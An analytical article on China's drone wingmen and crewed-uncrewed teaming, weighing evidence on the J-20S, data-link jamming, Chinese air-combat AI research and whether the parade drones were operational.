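Fu Qianshao told Zhao that the person in the back seat would operate the electronic warfare equipment as well as direct drones. Fu said one pilot "would be too busy" to do all this in real air combat. In Defense Mirror's *China Debuts “World’s First” Twin Seater Stealth Jet, J-20S*, Zhang Xuefeng called the second crew member a "mission commander" and compared the role to football's number ten, who can score but also directs the team.

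Fu mentioned other uses for the back seat, including training new pilots and taking over the controls if the pilot in front is injured, so the seat alone doesn't prove that the PLA built the aircraft to control drones. The statements by AVIC's designers are better evidence.

In a concept Aita describes, AI helps the person in the back seat process complex information and control several drones in real time. A 2024 article by Yang Lianzhen in the PLA's newspaper, which Aita also discusses, describes how such software might show a commander where the enemy is active, suggest targets and offer tactical options. In a cockpit, it could let the crew member choose between two suggested plans, for example, instead of reading the raw data from four drones.

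These accounts describe a goal. Aita thinks the parade was a sign that controlling drones from crewed aircraft "is becoming a reality", but it didn't show the J-20S and the drones working together.

It is also unclear whether the PLA thinks a second crew member is essential. The anniversary film shows a GJ-11 with a single-seat J-20. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) took this as a sign that single-seat fighters can coordinate with drones too, but noted that the clip shows only formation flying.

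### Can one pilot direct six drones?

US Air Force officials have been more optimistic about pilots working alone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they have said tests show that the lone pilot of an F-22 can comfortably direct up to six CCAs. Their view may differ from Fu's because the two sides mean different things by directing a drone. A pilot would struggle to steer two drones, but could probably handle several if software did the flying and the pilot only had to mark a radar and order a drone to jam it.

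In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, who led force design for the US Air Force, similarly said that one fighter could control more drones than the service had expected, and that "simple autonomy" was enough to reduce the pilot's workload (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*). He would not give the number, which was classified. Earlier American plans had mostly assumed two drones per fighter. The head of Lockheed Martin said F-35 pilots could already control eight, though his company makes the F-35 and has a commercial interest in the claim.

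Publicly disclosed US flights have involved fewer drones. In a training exercise, two fighter pilots each controlled two drones (Hodges, 2025, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control one drone, which Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) called a first for the CCA effort. Officials had mentioned the six-drone tests before that flight, so those tests probably took place in simulators. Simulators can measure how many drones a pilot can keep track of, but they have a harder time reproducing the fear and physical strain of combat, or a radio that keeps cutting out.

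Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force was less confident in a more recent statement. He said that the mental load on pilots exceeded what they could process in real time, according to a TWZ report of 2 December 2026 cited in the ifeng.com commentary. The commentary presents this as support for China's use of two-seat fighters.

Cropsey's remark weakens the claim that one pilot can comfortably direct six drones, at least in a complicated battle. It doesn't show that two people could. A second person lets the pilot concentrate on flying and fighting, but that person also has limited attention and other equipment to operate. Both countries are therefore counting on software to filter the information, whether it goes to one person or two.

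### What happens when the enemy jams the data link?

Coordinating a crewed fighter with drones requires fast, secure and resilient radio links, according to El Español's *China dedica el segundo asiento de su caza biplaza J-20S* (2026). Deng, the FH-97A's designer, told Global Times that antennas built into the drone's skin make it difficult to jam, and that its link works on several frequency bands. Both features could help, but Deng gave no test results.

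A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a receiver uses. Flying ahead of its fighter makes the drone easier to jam, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. For example, a drone might be 150 km ahead of its fighter and 50 km from an enemy jammer with the same transmitting power as the fighter. The jammer would be a third as far away, so its signal would reach the drone nine times as strong as the fighter's orders.

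The drone's reports to the fighter have a better chance of getting through. If the fighter, drone and jammer are in a line, the jammer is 200 km from the fighter and the drone only 150 km, so at equal power the drone's signal arrives almost twice as strong as the jammer's noise. The crew might still see what the drone sees but be unable to tell it what to do. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can improve the chances of getting a signal through, while a more powerful jammer reduces them.

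If the reports stop as well, the crew's information quickly goes out of date. An enemy aircraft flying at 900 km/h can be 15 km from its last known position after one minute. The crew would still know roughly where to look, but not precisely enough to fire a missile.

How much a drone can do without the link depends on its job:

| Job | What it could still do | What the crew would lose |
|---|---|---|
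| Forward sensor | keep tracking and recording | warning and targeting data |
| Decoy | fly a planned route and draw attention | the ability to change the deception |
| Jammer | jam frequencies set before take-off | the ability to switch targets or stop the jamming |
| Missile carrier | bring its missiles home | its missiles, unless software can choose targets and fire |
| Attacker of air defences | strike a fixed site chosen before take-off | the ability to redirect it to launchers that have moved |

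The simplest precaution is to program the drone to fly home when it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat a whole formation of drones with jamming alone. Designers therefore have a strong reason to let the drones do more by themselves, starting with avoiding threats and continuing a task the crew has already assigned.

Keeping the drone closer to the fighter would help too. Kunkel thought a drone was less likely to lose contact if a crewed aircraft was next to it. But the closer the drone stays, the less warning it gives. In the example above, a drone 30 km ahead would add only one minute of warning.

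## How much could these drones decide without a human?

A drone that has lost its data link can fly home much more easily than it can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner. Chinese institutes have published a lot of research on software for these tasks and tested some of it in flight, but almost no public evidence connects that research to the drones in the parade.

### Why air combat favours autonomy

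Zhang Xuefeng, who doubts that remote control can work in air combat, told Global Times that drones need "a high degree of autonomous capability" for it, according to *Wingman, Air Superiority Drones Debut at China’s V-Day Parade*. The main problem is delay. If a remote pilot's orders take one second to have any effect, two jets flying at each other, each at 900 km/h, will be 500 m closer before the drone responds. In a turning fight at that speed, a fighter pulling nine g, about the most a trained pilot can stand, would turn roughly 20 degrees in the same second, so the drone would be responding to the opponent's old heading.

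A one-second delay is realistic for a drone controlled by satellite. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, the drone's video takes about a quarter of a second to reach the ground, and the operator's order takes another quarter to return. Video processing and the operator's reaction time can easily take up the rest. For an operator in a fighter 150 km away, the radio round trip takes only about a thousandth of a second, but the operator still needs time to look at the screen, decide and give the order.

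The delay in controlling a drone remotely is a good reason to let software do the manoeuvring, but a much weaker reason to let it choose targets at long range. If a drone detects an enemy aircraft 100 km away and the two are closing at 500 metres per second, they won't meet for 200 seconds, so a person may have time to study the track and approve a shot. Jamming is a better argument for letting software choose targets, because a person can't approve a shot without a working link.

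### The evidence, task by task

The table covers seven tasks that people tend to lump together as "autonomy". Its last column concerns the drones that were on the trucks.

| Task | Chinese claims | Demonstrated in China | Evidence about the parade drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | the navy can operate stealth drones from large ships | a GJ-21 took off from and landed on a ship | the GJ-21 was in the parade; nothing on the four new jets |
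| Navigation | an added module could provide real-time navigation | a reconnaissance drone patrolled over the South China Sea | nothing specific |
| Formation flying | wingman drones can fly close to crewed jets | a GJ-11 flew with a J-20 | nothing on the four new jets |
| Sharing tasks among drones | the parade drones "coordinate autonomously" | groups of other drones made coordinated flights | the slogan |
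| Air-combat manoeuvre | software can react far faster than people | software won a mock dogfight between two small drones | nothing |
| Recognising a target | the FH-97A can detect targets by itself | simulations of related software | Type B seems to have an infrared sensor; its software is unknown |
| Deciding to fire | the FH-97A can attack once a person authorises it | human operators hit a target with a GJ-11 | nothing |

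Autopilots have handled versions of the first three tasks for decades. The ship landing was probably the most demanding of the Chinese examples, because the runway moves. Global Times reports that the GJ-21 landed on the assault ship *Sichuan* in late October 2026, but not how much of the flying a person did. The same article reports that a WZ-7 flew the South China Sea patrol over Huangyan Dao (Scarborough Shoal). A long patrol shows that a drone can follow a route, but it could do so with ordinary satellite navigation. Navigating while an enemy jams the satellite signals would be much harder.

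Formation flying also requires less judgement than it might appear to, because a drone can hold its place by measuring its distance from the leader and correcting any error. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Beijing now advertises the GJ-11 as working with the J-16 heavy fighter as well as the J-20. These flights are more relevant to the GJ-21, which shares the GJ-11's basic design, than to the new jets.

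If Types A and B can fly, they must have some autonomy, because they have no tails and need software to keep the nose straight. That kind of autonomy is unrelated to choosing whom to attack.

### How software learns to dogfight

Much of the Chinese research on AI pilots uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. At each step, a neural network takes in numbers such as the position, speed and heading of both aircraft and chooses an action, such as a harder left turn. A simulator calculates what happens next, and a scoring rule gives the software a reward. It might earn a point for every moment spent behind the opponent and lose a hundred for hitting the ground. Over many fights, the training algorithm adjusts the network to pick actions that led to high scores more often.

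The score is usually a weighted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the software makes ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, which is enough to learn from in a dogfight.

Missile fights at long range are harder to learn. A choice made at the start might not bring a reward for 200 seconds, or 2,000 decisions. Training discounts the reward with each decision, so it would count for about two billionths of its original value, and the algorithm would hardly connect the choice with the result. One remedy is to have the network decide less often and leave the details to an ordinary autopilot. With one decision every five seconds, the same reward would keep about 67% of its value.

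### The 2023 dogfight

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues moved this kind of software from the simulator to a real aircraft, as described in *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (2023). The project leader, Huang Jiangtao, works at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute in Sichuan. The flight took place before 8 October 2022, when the journal received the paper.

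The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a fight between two small fixed-wing drones, one flown by software and the other by a person on the ground. The person attacked first, but the software countered and got behind. The person then dived, hoping the software's drone would follow and crash. Instead, the software positioned its drone to catch the other as it pulled up. The person also tried slowing suddenly and changing course to make the pursuer overshoot. After about 90 seconds, the researchers stopped the fight because the person couldn't get away.

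The software ran on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer module, and made 1,000 decisions a second. Two jets closing at 500 m per second would move half a metre closer between decisions, compared with 500 m during the remote pilot's one-second delay.

This was a real flight, which makes it better evidence than most research on AI pilots. But the contest favoured the software. Its opponent was flying remotely, which Zhang Xuefeng considers unsuitable for air combat, and so couldn't feel the aircraft move. The newspaper describes a single fight and gives no win rate. It also reports that the software used data from sensors on the aircraft "or from the ground", so the software may not have had to find its opponent by itself. And because there was only one other aircraft, the software didn't have to work out which one was the enemy.

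Smithsonian Magazine's *Up to Speed* (2024) reports that American researchers tested an AI pilot by having it fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in a dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human.

Huang's team claimed that its software doesn't depend on a particular plane's hardware, and the newspaper took this to mean that the software could fly almost any PLA fighter. That seems optimistic, because a turn that suits a light drone might stall a heavy jet or break its wings. The software would at least need a new controller for each aircraft, and probably more training.

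The same centre had worked on simulated fights between a drone and a jet fighter. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI team claims big win*, the researchers said their software learned thousands of times as fast as comparable American technology. Fast learning saves computing time, but it doesn't necessarily mean the trained software flies better. The Chinese air force has also used AI in its pilots' simulator training. Janes thought the training probably focused on close-range fights, though the PLA's newspaper gave no details of the scenarios.

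Huang's team predicted that 25 to 40% of future air combat would take place at close range. By that estimate, most of it would happen at longer range, where close-range skill doesn't help. There, a drone has to find its opponent with sensors and decide when a missile has a good chance of hitting.

### Why success in a simulator may not carry over

AI pilots need far more practice than real aircraft can provide. Flight data are scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out, so researchers train the software in simulators. The more closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match the real ones, the more of the training carries over to real flight.

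*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes software trained to steer a small aircraft into another one. In outdoor tests, the system had trouble keeping a real moving aircraft in view. When it failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad steering or a poor estimate of the target's position. They switched to virtual targets and recorded six flights against a stationary one and eight against a moving one. In these flights, the aircraft flew much as it had in the simulator.

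Seemingly minor differences between training and flight caused other problems. In training, each run ended when the aircraft reached its target. In the air, the aircraft flew straight through the virtual target and then turned sharply to find it again, which training had never covered. On some earlier flights, the software also received position data only 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained on 40 to 50 updates a second. A jet flying at 900 km/h travels 25 m between updates at 10 a second, but only 5 m at 50 a second.

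In these tests, the software's steering carried over to real flight better than its ability to see. If ground sensors supplied the opponent's position in the Chinese dogfight, that test did not include the harder task of locating the opponent.

Huang and another member of his group helped with a more recent flight test. In *基于深度强化学习的无人机智能飞行控制试验*, Quan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to fly a scale-model aircraft. The network controlled the elevator and the thrust, which govern pitch and speed, but it did not handle turns. This is a different problem from a dogfight because the network moved the controls directly, so a bad output could make the aircraft lose control.

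Quan and colleagues call lack of confidence in the "black box" the main obstacle to practical use. Engineers can analyse the equations of a conventional autopilot to find out when it will become unstable, but they can't tell from a neural network's learned numbers what it will do in a situation it has never met. The test flights went well, but the researchers describe the results as preliminary. Their caution makes it less likely that China had solved the problem for full-size fighters by 2025, although the PLA may have better software that it keeps secret.

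### Fighting beyond visual range

Some of the newest Chinese work deals with long-range combat. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open simulator for it. Tan is at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. The simulated aircraft include the American F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22. The AI chooses a heading, height and speed and decides when to release a weapon, while a separate controller for each aircraft moves the control surfaces. This makes it easier to use the same AI on different aircraft, and the AI doesn't have to make thousands of tiny decisions.

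Sun and Tan's experiments with two standard training methods show that their simulator works with existing software, but they are not evidence that an AI can beat a good pilot. The simulator includes scripted opponents, and an AI can learn to exploit their predictable patterns without learning to fight other opponents. The real performance of the F-22's radar and missiles is also secret, so an open simulator must use public estimates.

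*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* finds that most research on long-range air combat covers fights between one aircraft and one opponent. This fits poorly with the PLA's plans, which involve groups, but some Chinese researchers do study groups. In *基于强化学习的多机协同超视距空战决策算法*, Wang, Gong and colleagues modelled how several drones move, how far their radars reach and where their missiles can hit. Their method trains the drones using information from all of them, but each drone then makes its own decisions. They also gave the neural network a memory of recent events, which helps it recognise an opponent's tactics.

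Wang and colleagues report that their drones learned to attack and defend together through reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. This method could be useful against jamming, since a drone that has practised with its partners may still act sensibly when it can't hear from them. *深度强化学习驱动的超视距空战自主决策方法* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also applies reinforcement learning to long-range combat.

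Another Chinese team tried to predict an enemy pilot's next manoeuvre. The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* (2025) describes software that studies infrared images for millimetre-scale changes in an aircraft's control surfaces, such as the two-metre elevator of an F-15. A second network uses those changes to predict the manoeuvre before it fully develops. In simulations, the system kept targeting errors below two metres, which the team called a tenfold improvement on older methods.

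The laws of optics make this much harder in a real fight. An infrared camera with a lens 10 cm wide, working at a wavelength of four thousandths of a millimetre, can at best separate details about 5 cm apart at a distance of 1 km, or about half a metre apart at 10 km. Software can sometimes measure movements smaller than the finest visible detail, but haze, vibration and the target's own motion interfere. The method might help in a close dogfight or against an aircraft near an anti-aircraft gun, but it is unlikely to reveal a pilot's intentions at missile range.

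### Hongshan and coordination among many drones

Chinese companies are more willing to advertise drone coordination than air-combat software. Feihong, the state-owned company that makes the FH-97A, also develops Hongshan, a system for managing groups of uncrewed vehicles. The company presented the first version at the 2024 Zhuhai air show, where the demonstrations focused on coordinated group flights. In late November 2026, *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) described a new version to be shown in December.

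The upgraded Hongshan can connect drones with uncrewed ground vehicles and boats, and Feihong says it can also help defend against enemy drones. The system combines reports from different sensors, simulates the battlefield and uses AI to draft a plan of attack. After the attack, it estimates how well the plan worked. Feihong also says different machines will be able to form groups by themselves, share information and adjust when conditions change.

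For the 2026 show, the company planned a command centre in Zhuhai that would send orders "almost instantly" to a base about 2,600 km away in Inner Mongolia. Global Times had reported a similar long-distance link before the 2024 show, when staff in Zhuhai were to command a group of FH-95 electronic-warfare drones at a base in Inner Mongolia, also 2,600 km away. The main advance claimed for 2026 is the wider range of machines and tasks.

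Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Liang that the remote machines need to make some decisions themselves to compensate for satellite delays, which also make remote piloting harder. The delay matters less for an order like "search this valley" than for "turn left now", so a system like Hongshan works best when people give broad orders and software handles the details.

Feihong has not explained how Hongshan divides up the work, but software can do this by comparing travel times. Suppose drone 1 can reach target X in 40 seconds and target Y in 60, while drone 2 needs 50 seconds for X and 100 for Y. If drone 1 takes the nearer target, drone 2 has to go to Y and the job takes 100 seconds. If they swap targets, it takes 60. The drones can recalculate if one of them drops out.

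The software can do that calculation without identifying what X and Y are. A person could have studied both closely before putting them on the list, and the drones would still be coordinating autonomously.

State television has made bolder claims about small drones. According to *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm*, it said that one person could control more than 200 of them and that they could keep working together without contact with the operator. An earlier model in that family, shown in 2024, had a top speed of about 100 km/h. Coordinating jets is harder because they fly about nine times as fast, at 900 km/h, and losing one in a collision costs far more.

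There is no public evidence that the parade drones use Hongshan. Feihong has published standards so that other manufacturers can connect their vehicles, but the makers of Types A and B are unconfirmed, and the PLA might prefer a different system for its most secret aircraft.

### From coordinating to fighting alone

Newdick reports Feihong's claim that the FH-97A can detect and engage a target on its own once a human operator has authorised the action. China's state radio, in *第十六届中国航展明日开幕* (2026), adds that the drone can fight alone or as part of a group.

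How much the FH-97A decides depends largely on what the operator authorises. The operator might approve an attack on one particular aircraft. But if the permission covers any hostile aircraft in an area for the next 20 minutes, software chooses the targets and the FH-97A is an autonomous weapon. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 300 km in 20 minutes, so an airliner that was far outside the area when the operator gave permission could be inside it before the permission expires. Feihong's wording is consistent with both kinds of permission.

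Telling friend from enemy is difficult even for people. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded signal from their own side. An aircraft that doesn't answer could be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Software would have to weigh other clues, such as the aircraft's route, its radar transmissions and its shape in an infrared image, and an enemy would try to fake some of these.

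Public accounts of live weapons use also include human operators. Global Times reports that two air force drone operators hit the target with the first shot in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike. It is unclear from the report how much the drone did by itself, but Chinese state television credited the operators.

Song, the commentator who praised Hongshan, distinguishes between drones that crewed aircraft control and true air-combat drones that could accompany a fighter as wingmen. He told Global Times in November 2026 that the second kind needs highly advanced AI and is "still under development and not yet a reality". The ifeng.com commentary also predicts that drones will depend on crewed jets for a long time. Neither source is official, and both may lack information about secret projects. Still, their caution is more believable because commentators in Chinese media have little reason to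 play down their country's weapons.

TWZ writes that China seems to have "far fewer qualms" than the United States about letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but it cites no Chinese policy or test to support this. It also acknowledges that outside observers don't know whether Type B would follow a crewed fighter, take orders from the ground or shoot down aircraft with some autonomy.

State media's claim has hardly changed since the parade. In December 2026, Liang still used the phrase "autonomous collaboration" to describe the drones.

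If a drone can already find an aircraft, follow it and get into a firing position, letting it fight without human control may take little more than changing a software setting that requires approval to fire. The PLA could turn off that requirement in a war, perhaps only for drones that have lost their data link, and a spectator at an air show couldn't tell whether it was on. But the drone would then have to distinguish a fighter from an airliner by itself, and a mock dogfight with one opponent in an otherwise empty sky doesn't test that ability.

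## Were they working aircraft, and where do they stand now?

On 20 August 2025, two weeks before the parade, Chinese officials said that all the equipment in it was already in service. General Wu Zeke told the press that it was "domestically produced active-duty main battle equipment", in Aita's translation. Kadidal quotes a similar statement from the same day, which adds that some of it would make its "public debut". If these statements were literally true, PLA units were already using four types of jet-powered combat drone that China had never officially shown.

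An official could call an aircraft "in service" or "active" at any point after the first delivery to a military unit, so neither term establishes that the drones were ready to fight. The manufacturer normally tests a new aircraft first. A unit then receives a few and works out how to fly, maintain and use them. Later the unit can take them into combat in at least a limited way, a stage armed forces call initial operational capability.

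The claim is fairly well supported for the crewed aircraft. On 22 September, 19 days after the parade, the PLA released footage of three of the types shown there taking off from the aircraft carrier *Fujian*. They were the KJ-600 radar plane, the naval J-35 and the J-15T, which according to Kadidal had entered service earlier that year.

The official description of the drones as active equipment holds up less well for the GJ-21, the naval flying wing at the front of the drone line-up. Global Times called its take-off and landing on the *Sichuan* in late October 2026, almost 14 months after the parade, a breakthrough that enabled the navy to fly stealth drones from large ships. On 6 December 2026, a headline in the Yangtse Evening Post, a Chinese newspaper, still described the *Sichuan* as about to join the fleet. The navy may have been flying GJ-21s from land, or from another ship, without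 publicising it. But if the drone was "active" in September 2025, it had not yet begun its main job.

In November 2026, Song Zhongping said that true wingman drones were "not yet a reality". This also appears to conflict with the official claim, because the parade had included drones labelled as wingmen. But he was excluding drones that a crew controls, so he may have been using a stricter standard than the organisers.

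### Real aircraft or mock-ups?

Nobody outside the programme could be sure that the objects on the trucks could fly. TWZ wrote that Type B "may well already be flyable" but might also be a very realistic mock-up. Inside Unmanned Systems also wrote that an elaborate mock-up was possible, and described the smaller drones as less detailed.

The landing gear is modest evidence that engineers had designed both aircraft, and weaker evidence that these two examples could fly. Kadidal noticed that the bay for Type B's rear wheels runs along the body, while Type A's rear wheels seem to fold into the underside of the wing. Someone who only needed two convincing shapes for a parade would have had little reason to work out two ways of stowing the wheels. However, a good mock-up of a real design would copy its landing gear too.

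Chinese organisations have displayed mock-ups of aircraft they were still developing. Newdick reports that the first FH-97, shown at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, was a mock-up. The *Sichuan* also carried a mock-up of the GJ-21. Real aircraft followed in both cases. If one of the parade drones was a mock-up, the official claim was false for that object, but a flying version might still have existed elsewhere.

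At least one tailless Chinese drone was flying before the parade. A video on the social network Weibo in late July 2025 showed it in formation with a turboprop transport, either a Y-8 or a Y-9, with a similar aircraft following separately, according to The Star's *Is this new tailless UAV China’s answer to next-generation drone warfare?* (2025). The drone's diamond-shaped delta wing roughly matches Type B's, but that isn't enough to identify it as Type B. The Star published its report more than a month before the parade, so it could not compare the two.

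The transports may have carried engineers or cameras, which would suggest an early stage of testing. The clip doesn't show the drone's top speed, because the drone had to fly slowly enough for a turboprop to keep up.

Pictures of another stealthy jet appeared in August. In TWZ's *New Chinese Stealth Tactical Jet Breaks Cover*, Rupprecht said he thought it was one of China's CCA designs and that it differed significantly from the drone in the July video. TWZ said there was a strong possibility that it was a larger, more advanced combat drone, better suited to operating independently. The pictures suggest that China had more than one programme under way, but they don't show that either of the large parade drones had flown.

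### Serial numbers and the base at Hotan

All four new drones had five-digit serial numbers beginning with 53. Kadidal gives 53636 for Type A and 53536 for Type B, and The Aviationist gives 53431 and 53432 for the small ones. Analysts had previously seen similar numbers on aircraft of a drone brigade at Hotan, an airbase in far western Xinjiang.

The numbers made the drones seem to belong to a working unit, which would support the official claim. But even if the numbers are genuine, they connect the drones with testing more than with front-line service. Kadidal describes Hotan as a test site for new aircraft, especially drones, and Janes has identified a drone operating area near the south-eastern end of its runway.

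They might also be only paint, since it is easy to put a number on a mock-up or repaint an aircraft for a special occasion, as Rupprecht suspected had happened to the GJ-21. Newdick is similarly careful about the air force markings on the FH-97A at the 2026 Zhuhai show. He writes that, if authentic, they could mean the drone is being evaluated with the air force in mind, which is still far from being in service with a squadron.

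The third digit of the four numbers is 4 on both small drones, 5 on Type B and 6 on Type A. A unit testing several designs might group its numbers this way, but so might someone preparing a parade. The numbers also aren't evidence of how many drones China has built. For example, 53636 does not mean that this was the thirty-sixth Type A.

It isn't clear who commands the unit at Hotan either. Xinjiang falls under the PLA's Western Theatre Command, one of the regional headquarters that would run a war. Kadidal says the unit's identity is unknown, but Janes infers that it reports directly to the Central Military Commission in Beijing and not to a theatre command. That would make sense for an experimental programme that the leadership wanted to supervise closely. This chain of command would apply to the parade drones only if they belonged to the unit.

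### Mass production or prototypes?

Two days after the parade, Aita went much further, writing that the small swept-wing drone was "highly likely" to be entering mass production. He thought so mainly because the manufacturer of the FH-97 had been developing stealthy jet drones for years and Chinese officials had stressed that they would show only active-duty equipment.

The second reason depends on the official claim being true, so it can't help confirm it. Aita acknowledged this, writing that rapid deployment would follow if the officials' explanations were "taken at face value".

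The first reason has weakened since he wrote. According to Newdick, the redesigned FH-97A was still in flight testing in December 2026. If the swept-wing parade drone was an early example of this aircraft, mass production in September 2025 would have been surprisingly early for a design still in testing 15 months later. If it was a different aircraft, as its single engine suggests, the FH-97's long development is little evidence of how far the parade drone had got. According to Aita, many Western analysts predicted in 2024 that the FH-97 would not be in large-scale service until at least 2029. That forecast still looks reasonable.

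Kadidal wrote that the large drones, Types A and B, were "likely prototypes" in operational testing, possibly on the way to an initial operational capability. In operational testing, a military unit checks whether an aircraft is useful for its missions, not just whether it flies safely. Aita's assessment sounds like the opposite of Kadidal's but concerns a small drone, so both could be right. A small subsonic wingman should be easier to finish than a tailless drone the size of a fighter.

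Of the two, Kadidal's view fits the evidence better. It explains the link with Hotan, and it would be consistent with officials calling the drones active because a military unit had received them. It also doesn't assume a production line, for which there was no direct evidence.

### What became public after the parade

By December 2026, China had revealed much more about some of these designs than others. The table includes the GJ-11 because the GJ-21 is based on it, and the FH-97A because Aita linked it to one of the parade drones.

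| Design | Flight made public | Weapon use made public | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | with J-20 and J-16D jets | a live-fire strike | in service, announced in November 2025 |
| GJ-21 | take-off and landing on the *Sichuan* | none known | ship trials in October 2026 |
| GJ-12, one of the two small wingman drones | none confirmed | none known | named in December 2026 |
| The other small wingman drone | none confirmed | none known | no name announced |
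| Type A | none confirmed | none known | no name announced |
| Type B | none confirmed; the drone in the July 2025 video has a similar wing | none known | no name announced |
| FH-97A, absent from the parade | test flights | none known | in testing, shown at Zhuhai in 2026 |

The two slower types also became easier to identify. China's state radio highlighted the folding rotor blades of the Wuzhi-2, which may be the parade's helicopter. The air force showed two versions of the GJ-3, the family the armed scout probably belongs to. Fu Qianshao told the station that the GJ-3A has a three-bladed propeller, while the GJ-3B has five blades, a more powerful engine and more antennas on its back. A clear photograph of the parade drone's propeller could therefore rule out at least one version.

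### The GJ-11 goes from display to live fire

China first showed the GJ-11 at a parade in 2019. At the Zhuhai air show two years later, Global Times reporters saw it with its two belly bays open and several guided bombs in each. The air force did not announce that it was in service until November 2025, in its anniversary film.

A J-16D, the electronic-warfare version of the J-16 fighter, joined the drone and the J-20 in the film. Song called the three aircraft a perfect combination for breaking through enemy defences. The J-16D can jam radars from a distance, which would help the two stealthy aircraft get closer before the defenders notice them.

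The drone's nickname changed from "Sharp Sword" to "Mysterious Dragon" (*Xuanlong*). Defense-Aerospace's *PLAAF Reveals GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Flying With J-20 Fighter* interprets the old name as referring to early demonstrators and the new one to production aircraft in regular units. That fits the announcement, but the name change alone would be poor evidence.

State television revealed the first live-fire strike on 9 November 2026. The two operators named in the report, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, were among the first female drone operators the air force had trained on its own, and their conversion training took five months. GJ-11 operators work in a command cabin and control the entire flight, including the angle at which the aircraft points and banks. A training session usually lasts more than six hours. A transport plane can carry the cabin to the front, where the operators might not have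 to rely on a satellite link.

Zhang Xuefeng told state television that the GJ-11 had achieved combat capability the moment its munitions hit the target. That claim is generous, because a hit in training is good evidence that the aircraft, weapon and crew can work together, but it doesn't show how they would perform against an enemy that jams the data link or shoots back. Global Times doesn't describe the target. It also gives no date for the strike, so it is unclear whether the drone entered service before or after it first fired a live weapon.

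Public evidence shows that the GJ-11 has flown with fighters and, separately, that operators in a cabin have used it to hit a target. No public account describes a fighter crew ordering the drone to attack, which is the part of crewed-uncrewed teaming that would matter most in a war.

About six years passed between the GJ-11's first parade and the announcement that it was in service. If Types A and B took as long, their announcement would come in late 2031. But one earlier drone is a weak basis for a forecast, and the PLA can choose to reveal an aircraft early or late in its development.

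### A parade drone gets a name at Zhuhai

The Zhuhai air show, held every two years in southern China, is the country's main aviation exhibition. The 2026 show opened on 7 December and was due to run until the 13th. According to Liang, the GJ-12 was already at the site on 2 December. 央视新闻 revealed its name two days later.

The name GJ-12 is better evidence of progress than the serial numbers. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the PLA usually announces designations only late in an aircraft's development. The name belongs to the same series as GJ-11 and GJ-3. The air force also put the drone in its own display area beside the GJ-3A and GJ-3B, and China Youth Daily calls it the air force's new-generation stealth wingman. All this suggests that the air force has adopted the design, or at least plans to.

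But neither China Youth Daily nor the state radio reports how many GJ-12s exist, which unit has them or whether the drone has flown. The GJ-11 also stood in a static display at Zhuhai in 2021, with bombs in its bays, four years before the air force announced that it was in service. The GJ-12 may be further along in development than the GJ-11 was then, but a static display doesn't show whether it is.

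Before the airshow, Zhang had said it would be worth watching whether a GJ-11 flew in formation with fighters. People's Daily's *China's flagship airshow opens with advanced military equipment making public debuts* (2026) lists the crewed J-20A, J-35A and Y-20B among the aircraft that flew on the opening day. In one hall, the organisers hung two wingman drones above a J-35A, and 央视新闻 asked whether the fighter would operate this way in future. The display may reflect such a plan, but it doesn't confirm one.

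State television's footage of the show also included a second stealthy drone, which the public had not seen before. Fu said it looked something like a loyal wingman, but he could see no internal weapons bay and suggested it might be a target drone, which other aircraft would use for practice. A stealthy Chinese drone is therefore not necessarily a combat drone.

The real FH-97A was the other important arrival, five years after the first FH-97 mock-up appeared at the same show. Newdick writes that it is now flying "along with other Chinese CCAs". The other CCAs might include some of the parade drones, but the phrase doesn't identify any.

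### Where are Types A and B?

There seems to be no public photograph or video that clearly shows Type A or Type B in flight, and no satellite image published since the parade appears to show either at an operational base. The satellite image from Shenyang was taken before the parade.

Both drones were also missing from recent Chinese coverage of the country's combat drones. State radio's guide to the most notable drones at Zhuhai covered about a dozen types, including a solar-powered one and a cargo carrier, but neither of the large tailless designs. Global Times left them out of its survey of the PLA's drone family in November 2026. AVIC did bring a stealthy uncrewed fighter concept to Zhuhai, but Fan and Liang saw only models of it (*China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, 2026).

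The lack of sightings has several possible explanations. The PLA may be testing the drones in secret, perhaps at Hotan, where far fewer people could photograph them than near a factory in a large city. Testing may have gone badly. If the two designs were competing for one contract, the PLA may have dropped one or still be deciding. Drones already in regular service would be harder to hide, because they would need shelters, crews and frequent training flights. The lack of sightings is therefore fair evidence against large-scale service but weak evidence against a small test programme.

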